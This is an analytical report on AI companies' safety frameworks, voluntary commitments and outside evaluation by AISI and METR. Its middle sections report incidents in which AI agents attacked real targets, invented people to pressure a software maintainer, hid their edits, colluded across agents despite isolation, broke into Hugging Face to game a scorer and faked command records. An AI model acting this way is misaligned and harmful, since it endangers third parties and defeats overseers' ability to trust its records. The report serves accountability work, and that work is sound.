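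Researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts, and within each part the more important criteria count for more. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a tentative one ("we may consider"). At least one researcher scored each criterion, and two others checked the results for consistency. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, followed by G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%.

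| Part of the framework | Median | Highest score | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying dangers | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Applying and checking safeguards | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The average of the four parts is (47 + 39 + 54 + 75) ÷ 4, or about 54%, which is three times the median. Most of the easy gains are in governance, from ordinary corporate arrangements that don't require a scientific breakthrough. G42 scored 90% both for its risk committee and for promising yearly external audits, OpenAI scored 90% for its advisory group, and Anthropic scored 90% for letting staff report violations anonymously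 without retaliation.

Analysing risk is harder, and even the best practices score only 39% on it. A company needs to decide what probability of catastrophe it will accept, then show that its thresholds and safeguards keep the risk below that level. No company gave such a probability. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't state what chance of causing it would be too high. Nor did any company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for people trying to get around them.

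None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for having a process to look for entirely new kinds of risk. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

None of the twelve companies got more than half marks for its promise to halt development. Four got half marks, including OpenAI, which lost marks because it didn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

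A low score may not mean a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues measured AI companies against industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and they admit the benchmark is aspirational. They also accept that some vague wording may be sensible while the science is uncertain. They give higher scores for commitments made in advance, so a framework with precise promises can score higher than a more flexible one that works better in practice.

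That helps explain why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. Meta's framework describes more specific ways a catastrophe could happen, and Google DeepMind's relies more on optional wording. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. These results can both be right, because AI Lab Watch tries to rate a company's safety work as a whole, not just its framework.

The graders also couldn't tell whether a threshold was set at the right level. A company could earn marks for defining one clearly, even if it was so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach it. Scoring involves judgement too, though the full reasoning is public. Readers may want to check G42's third place especially closely, since SaferAI helped to write its framework, as the paper discloses. Anthropic's score applies to version 2.2 of its policy, so it doesn't show whether the 2026 rewrite made the policy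 stronger or weaker.

A company may do more than its framework promises, or less. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company with a thin framework is careful or one with a detailed framework is careless. They think the frameworks currently work better for helping companies improve their own practices than for letting others hold them to account. Astra's release fits that description, because the framework gave OpenAI's staff a procedure to follow but gave outsiders no pass mark to check the result against.

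## How outsiders check what developers do

OpenAI designed, ran and graded most of the tests behind its published figures on Astra, and readers usually can't rerun those tests. Outsiders who want to know more have to test the model themselves, audit the company's controls or work inside the company. They learn more at each step but depend more on the company's permission.

### Four ways to check, and the Accord's auditors

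Anyone can read a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model, but the developer pays for it, picks the tests and decides what to leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) at least includes a log of later changes. Six days after release, for example, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. At a workshop two years earlier, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, had criticised this kind of reporting because "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

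Outside testers work with the model itself, sometimes with the company's filters switched off, but the company decides who can test the model and whether to release it afterwards. Test results can also be weaker evidence than they look. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, said evaluations become less accurate as testers move from a single model to many agents working together.

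An auditor examines the company as well as the model, so it needs internal records and people to question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes close to such an audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information, and more freedom over what it wrote, than outside evaluators had received before. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. METR couldn't have done this work a few years ago, when, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had run only informal pilots with companies and had no formal access arrangements.

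An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

| Check | What the checker sees | Who chooses and pays | Who sees the result | Power to stop a release |
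|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | What the company chooses to publish | The company | Everyone | None |
| Test before release | The model, sometimes without its filters | The company grants access; public bodies and nonprofits do much of the testing | The company, and the public if the tester publishes | None |
| Audit of controls | Internal records and staff, as agreed | The company has to agree; METR takes no fee | The company, then the public after redactions | None |
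| Embedded evaluator | Nearly what an employee sees | The company chooses; Anthropic pays its first one | Still under negotiation in October 2026 | None announced |
| Auditor under the 2026 Accord | Not specified | The company | A committee of the company's board | None |

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* pointed out that the Accord's signatories didn't say how the reviews should work. Their auditors could therefore end up almost anywhere on this scale. One company could give its auditor two weeks to read a folder of policies, while another could allow six months and access to every training log.

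### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers that give it access voluntarily. As a trusted partner, it can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which lets it see behaviour that customers would not.

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. The agents had to find a way through a simulated network, and the testers gave them open internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents targeted real people and organisations instead. Of the 19 such actions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer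 refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

Anthropic hadn't seen this in its own records. Anthropic (2026) studied four earlier break-ins by its models and reported that Claude had never tried to hide what it did or to coordinate with other agents. The company left AISI's case out of the study and planned to examine it separately. Without AISI's tests, the public would have had a milder picture of how Mythos 5 could behave.

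Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) went wrong, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves. Some agents picked up what an earlier one had left, so the runs affected each other, and the conditions were unusually permissive. Britain's AISI also couldn't tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic had more evidence about its own four cases, because it could search its training records and examine the models' internal activity, but it found no single cause. AISI's findings came too late to affect the original release, because Mythos 5 already had users in June.

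AISI made mistakes of its own. Some of its instructions misled agents into treating the task as impossible within the rules. It had no live monitoring of the exercise, and learned of the problem only when its general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff shut everything down within about an hour. AISI has since tightened its controls and plans to have METR review the incident. An outside tester who switches off a model's safeguards takes on some of the developer's responsibility for containing it.

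AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with no real targets. On 28 September it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), put the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The tests used a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber filters.

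OpenAI's published comparison had favoured Astra. When the company simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, its monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol, however, for searching for credentials. Both sets of results can be right, because a model may behave well in everyday coding and badly in a hacking exercise. But a reader with only OpenAI's comparison would have thought that Astra was safer than Sol in general. AISI had no power to hold Astra back, and it published its own account 25 days after OpenAI released the model.

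### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR had much closer access when it investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face in July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

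In July, OpenAI reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, however, found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. Although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a makeshift message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

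METR also found that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, where the record showed an agent doing one thing when it had actually done another. The fakes were small and obvious experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. But auditors of AI companies rely on such records, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better fakes.

On the first two visits the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check for missing agents, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant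 activity on the board. Auditors can use this method whenever a company selects the evidence, if they have a second set of records to compare it with.

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. These didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. They also didn't cover the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The researchers couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own staff.

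OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's report. It cut some context about how it had trained and used the main model. It also let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, though the private report quoted more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions METR had marked in the text.

A reader commenting on a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and wanted Congress to consider compelling it for severe incidents. But METR praised the exercise as an excellent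 precedent. OpenAI gave the researchers far more than it had to, but it could also keep them away from the questions that matter most for preventing a repeat. METR had called for investigations into how training produces such behaviour, which was one of the subjects it couldn't pursue.

### The pledges to take in embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, who should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that such evaluators should have "editorial independence". The companies then had to put these commitments into contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

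Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms. If it counts its first embedded evaluator as a new firm, that evaluator will need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

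Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture looks like a poor choice by that standard. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

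Anthropic has signed a separate agreement with METR to investigate its four break-ins. METR gets at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with staff who may share confidential information. These are much better terms than METR had at OpenAI. Before the investigation began, Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR when it noticed a set that its own search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed. It found the fourth break-in there.

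OpenAI was still finalising its contracts in October and promised details within weeks. It had just fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If staff avoid an embedded evaluator, the evaluator will learn much less than the formal terms of access suggest.

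### Dependence, secrecy and a shortage of people

The most common objection to outside evaluators is that they depend on the companies they judge. METR, a nonprofit, refuses payment from those companies but has acknowledged another form of dependence. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. This affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. If a nonprofit that took no fee felt this pressure, a firm that hopes to renew its contract will probably feel it more.

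Independent funding would therefore solve only part of the problem. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, but they would still need Anthropic to let them in. Participants in the 2024 workshop wanted legal protection, often called a "safe harbor", for outside evaluators. That would help people who test models the public can already use, but it wouldn't let anyone into a company's offices. A legal right of access would, and compulsory audits like those starting in Illinois in 2028 might too, depending on how much the auditors can see.

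Companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy, because an evaluator who watches one company train its models could take valuable methods to a rival. To prevent this, the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Having observers present could make staff less candid, and the bar would stop evaluators from comparing companies directly, which was a strength of METR's report on four companies.

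A trade secret may also be evidence of danger. For example, details of how a company trained a model can help a competitor copy it, but they can also help the public understand why it misbehaved. Anthropic's redaction of METR's analysis of research bottlenecks left readers with a similar gap. A statement about what the company removed, like the one METR published, partly solves the problem, because readers at least learn whether the evaluator considers the missing material important. More than 200 researchers, among them the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking for more, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

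There may also be too few people to do the auditing. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. Six companies need auditors under the Accord at about the same time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC the problem is partly money, because nobody has settled who will pay for this work or how evaluators can make a living from it.

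AI can do some of the reading. METR's three researchers couldn't have covered 1,300 transcripts in six days without it, since many ran to millions of tokens, the short chunks of text that models process. But the agents they used ran on Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time. METR couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. An auditor could reduce that risk by using a different developer's model, but the audited company would have to let a competitor's model read its most sensitive records.

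Large consultancies could supply more auditors quickly. They are also more likely than a small nonprofit to have other business with AI companies, as Accenture does, so a rule against such ties would exclude some of the firms best able to do this. Companies could accept the ties for now and disclose them with each audit, but readers would need to see the audit itself to judge whether the ties had affected it.

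## How many of the promises were kept

Outside auditors have published very little, so the evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises is mostly what the companies publish about themselves. By the end of 2024, that evidence covered about half of what they had promised the White House. Ten of the sixteen original signatories at Seoul produced the safety framework they had promised, one of them only as a draft. Nobody can score the 2026 Accord yet, because its first deadline is 31 December.

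### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of the 2023 promises. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. For example, it divides the promise to protect model weights into three questions, about secure storage, insider threats and staff access.

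The 16 companies received 480 scores in total. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got no point if the researchers found no document or too little detail. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. The team blames much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

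The scores are based on evidence published up to 31 December 2024, so they don't reflect anything published since. The average score was 52%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed about a year after the first group, had the lowest, at 13%.

| Promise | Average | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made neither got full marks |
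| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; five published safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing with government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Six companies scored zero |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
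| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero for protecting model weights, and the average was 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, and Amazon and Google each scored 33%. One of the paper's tables also gives Palantir full marks, which would leave ten companies at zero and raise the average for protecting weights to 23%. Using that table, the overall average would barely change, to 53%.

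A score of zero for weight security is weak evidence that a company is careless. Companies have good reason not to reveal their defences, and some signatories hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. But at least one company disclosed something on each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more without helping thieves.

The 92% at the top of the table is just as misleading. Only seven of the 16 companies made models that produce sound or images, and they averaged about 84%. The other nine got full marks for a promise that didn't apply to them, which added up to 36 points across four indicators. Excluding those points from both the points earned and the points possible lowers the overall average from 52% to about 48%.

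The low score for red-teaming is more worrying, because testing models before release was the first of the eight promises. Only Anthropic and OpenAI documented tests for every kind of risk named in the text. Reporting was similarly weak. Every company told the public what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to sell them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for publishing safety evaluations.

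### Early and late signatories

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 42.5%. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of the gap, since both groups had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises suited the first group's business better.

Inflection signed in July with the first group but scored only 37%, below the second group's average. The other six companies in the first group all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, and averaged 74%. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large frontier developer with staff to write safety documents.

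The White House also changed the terms between the two signings. For the second group, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the company's own best, rather than the industry's best. A company in the second group that hadn't released a stronger model could argue that some of its promises had not yet taken effect, but the researchers still scored its flagship model.

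### What a point proves

The scores depend on what companies disclose, so a company that ran a strict programme against insider threats but told nobody about it would score zero, while one that published an impressive description of a programme it barely ran would score one. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them.

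One odd-looking result is Anthropic's zero for helping with society's greatest challenges, a promise almost any AI company can keep. The researchers probably just found nothing that met their criteria, which is much weaker than finding that Anthropic broke the promise.

The scoring can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a useful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although the researchers noted that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

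A yes-or-no score also doesn't show how well a company kept a promise. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported on "bug bounties", which companies pay to outsiders who find flaws. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, found that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, because the wording was so vague that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied. Using evidence up to that December, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks for this promise. OpenAI may have improved its programme by then, but the score doesn't show what the programme covered.

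OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming, but according to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer, it rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week. A whistleblower said that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. This is one person's account, but it covers what the public documents leave out, and a company can run every kind of test it promised without leaving enough time to act on the results.

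Asking the companies directly helps only a little. Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the first seven signatories in 2024, and all except Inflection replied. She found more evidence of work on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research than on sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with hers.

### How companies explained the gaps

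Some companies dispute that they left anything out. In the White House text, companies were asked to give significant attention to whether models can copy themselves, and Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested for this. Meta told Transformer that it didn't test for self-replication specifically, but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor. Meta's argument is reasonable as a point about risk, since a model might have to break into other computers before it could copy itself onto them, but it is weaker as a defense of Meta's compliance, because the text lists cyber capabilities and self-replication separately.

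Meta also said it had kept its promise to share information, because it had published material on its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted this as public reporting and gave points for information sharing only when a company shared something it hadn't made public. Their reading makes more sense, because otherwise one document would satisfy two promises. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty but hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

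Late and missing reports on individual models are easier to identify. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its usual safety summary, and published one about three weeks later. Google explained that the March release was experimental. The 2023 commitments make no exception for experimental releases, though they don't set a deadline for reports. People were already using the model when the card was published, so it came too late to serve much of its purpose.

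In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. This defense works under the Seoul commitments, whose definition of the frontier moves as models improve, but less well under the 2023 text, which fixed the frontier at the level of GPT-4 and its rivals. Both cases are more than a year old, and OpenAI and Google have released many models since. The cases still show how a company can defend a missing report by choosing which promise, or which kind of release, to talk about.

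### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it had a deadline of 10 February 2025. An early copy of METR's regularly updated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows eleven published frameworks at around that time.

Ten of the eleven came from original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had only a draft, and the version that METR linked to in March has 20 February in its file name. So about 63% of the sixteen original signatories published something by roughly the deadline, or 56% without xAI.

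The eleventh framework came from Magic, a newer signatory. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February, three days before the deadline, that Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined the commitments, so it is a little harsh to count them as late. Nvidia published its framework by March, bringing the total to twelve out of twenty.

The total then stopped growing. In December 2025 METR still listed the same twelve companies. The other eight were:

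- **Nothing published:** 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai).
- **Partial cases:** IBM, which had summarised its existing rules without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

Some of these companies might argue that they don't train frontier models, the only ones the promise covers. Several companies that had published frameworks kept working on them. xAI, for example, replaced its draft with a full version. In December, METR found conditions for halting development in eight frameworks, up from seven in March.

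Later evidence covers only two of the missing companies. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, for the index it published that July. It found that Z.ai still had no published framework, and it told Mistral to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework either, but they aren't on the list of Seoul signatories, so they didn't break this promise.

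Counting published documents is a generous test. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked the sixteen original signatories against every part of the promise shortly after the deadline. Ten fell short, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project complained that even OpenAI and Microsoft had set vague thresholds, a weakness that later graders also found. Ten of the sixteen companies therefore kept their word by the document count, but only six did by The Midas Project's test.

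### Whether the promise made a difference

None of these figures shows what a company would have done without a promise, but the dates of the frameworks offer some evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, so the Seoul promise can't have caused them. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul announcement, though preparation for the summit may have led it to publish sooner.

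That leaves seven original signatories whose frameworks may have been prompted partly by the Seoul commitments. At least two of them, Cohere and xAI, dated their frameworks February 2025, the month of the deadline. This suggests that the deadline had some effect, because companies that had planned to publish anyway could have chosen any month. No new frameworks appeared between March and December 2025, which fits the same explanation, because companies that had missed the deadline had no later one to meet.

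Updates made in 2026 are weaker evidence that the promise had an effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The old promise may have prompted some of that work, but the law would have required much of it anyway.

Wang and colleagues propose that, six months after signing the White House commitments, companies report what they did for each promise and what they changed because of it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Such a page makes checking easier, but to show that a promise changed anything, it would also need to record what the company did before signing.

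### The newer scorecards

Two more recent indexes measure disclosure and safety practices in general, not whether companies kept a particular set of promises. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models. aicatnews' summary of the results, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reports that the average score fell to 40 out of 100. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest.

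The fall doesn't necessarily mean that every company became more secretive. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could get a lower score. They also added four companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. The title of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) is stronger than a comparison across different tests can support.

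IBM's first place also shows that transparency is a poor measure of compliance. Wang and colleagues gave IBM zero for red-teaming, and METR does not consider it to have published the framework it promised at Seoul. xAI is near the bottom for transparency but did publish a framework. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index scores were final before he started there, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

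The July 2026 AI Safety Index is the most recent of these scorecards. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh, Axios reported.

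The table gives the Future of Life Institute's grades in the four areas closest to what companies have promised.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | D |
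| xAI | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies got higher grades for sharing information than for assessing risk, and Meta got the same grade for both. Companies may be better at explaining themselves than at testing their models. But the panel sees much less of a company's private testing than of its publications, so a careful company that says little would probably show the same pattern. The company survey narrows this gap somewhat, though it relies on companies' own answers. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition.

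The grades also mix a company's own efforts with the rules where it operates. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, and the Future of Life Institute says their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Z.ai missed the only part of its Seoul commitment that had a deadline, which was publishing a framework, so its D- doesn't show that it partly kept that commitment.

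The panel considered no evidence from after 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's handling of Astra or anything companies have done under the Accord.

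## What companies did when a promise became costly

Most of the promises that researchers have scored were easy to keep. Writing a safety framework takes staff time, but no company has had to give up a product to publish one. A company that holds back a model can lose revenue, customers and its place at the front of the industry, so whether it does so when it has promised to is better evidence of how reliable its promises are.

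A company that pauses work for safety may still have reasons that have nothing to do with its promises. Three questions help to separate them:

1. Did a written rule require the act? If not, the company may have used good sense, but it wasn't keeping a promise.
2. Did the company act before the public learned of a problem? After a scandal, almost any company would do something.
3. Would law, liability or fear of embarrassment explain the act just as well?

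A decision can be clearly credited to the promise only if the answers are yes, yes and no. Hardly any decisions will pass all three tests, because a company can nearly always imagine being embarrassed. The third test became harder to pass in January 2026, when California's law on safety frameworks took effect and gave companies a legal reason to take their own rules seriously.

### Anthropic with and without a rule

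In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 staff, a new chatbot called Claude and no safety framework. Amodei decided to keep testing Claude instead of releasing it, because he wanted to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. No law or scandal forced the decision, so it passes the second and third tests, but it fails the first because no written rule existed. It is therefore rare evidence of what a company would have done if it had made no promise.

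Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg article, reports that Amodei found the delay "painful".

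This case does well on the first two tests. The policy required Anthropic to work out which safeguards a model needed, and the public knew nothing about the warning. Fear of blame could still explain the delay, since a company whose chatbot helped with an attack would face lawsuits and disgrace. The delay also lasted only a few days.

In May 2025 the policy led to more lasting changes. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its most capable models, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says that it developed these filters to comply with its policy, and that the cost was reasonable. In the same month it narrowed the standard's security requirements, which no longer included protecting model weights from employees with access to the systems that process them. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level didn't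 call for such protection. That may be right, but the company still met its standard partly by changing it.

### The pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, obliged the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the procedure in more detail. If a model needed stricter safeguards that Anthropic couldn't apply at once, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If that wasn't possible, it would withdraw the model from use or, for a security failure, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as that one until its security was good enough.

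A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold without similar safeguards. Anthropic would then have to admit how much risk AI systems, including its own, posed and press the US government to act.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the general pledge to pause. It gave three main reasons:

- The tests are too ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models arrive before such studies finish.
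- The federal government has given priority to competitiveness and growth, and has moved slowly on safety.
- One company may be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, whose highest security standard for model weights is "currently not possible".

Competition was a factor in all of these decisions. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

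The first reason is the weakest. Under the old policy, Anthropic treated a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, so it already had a way to deal with ambiguous tests. The third is much better. A company that promises something impossible will eventually have to break the promise or redefine it, and Anthropic says it could have defined its highest safeguards so that they were easy to meet. Instead, it changed the policy openly.

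But Anthropic also concedes that the problem it was preparing for, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". It removed the pledge before keeping it required a sacrifice, so nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

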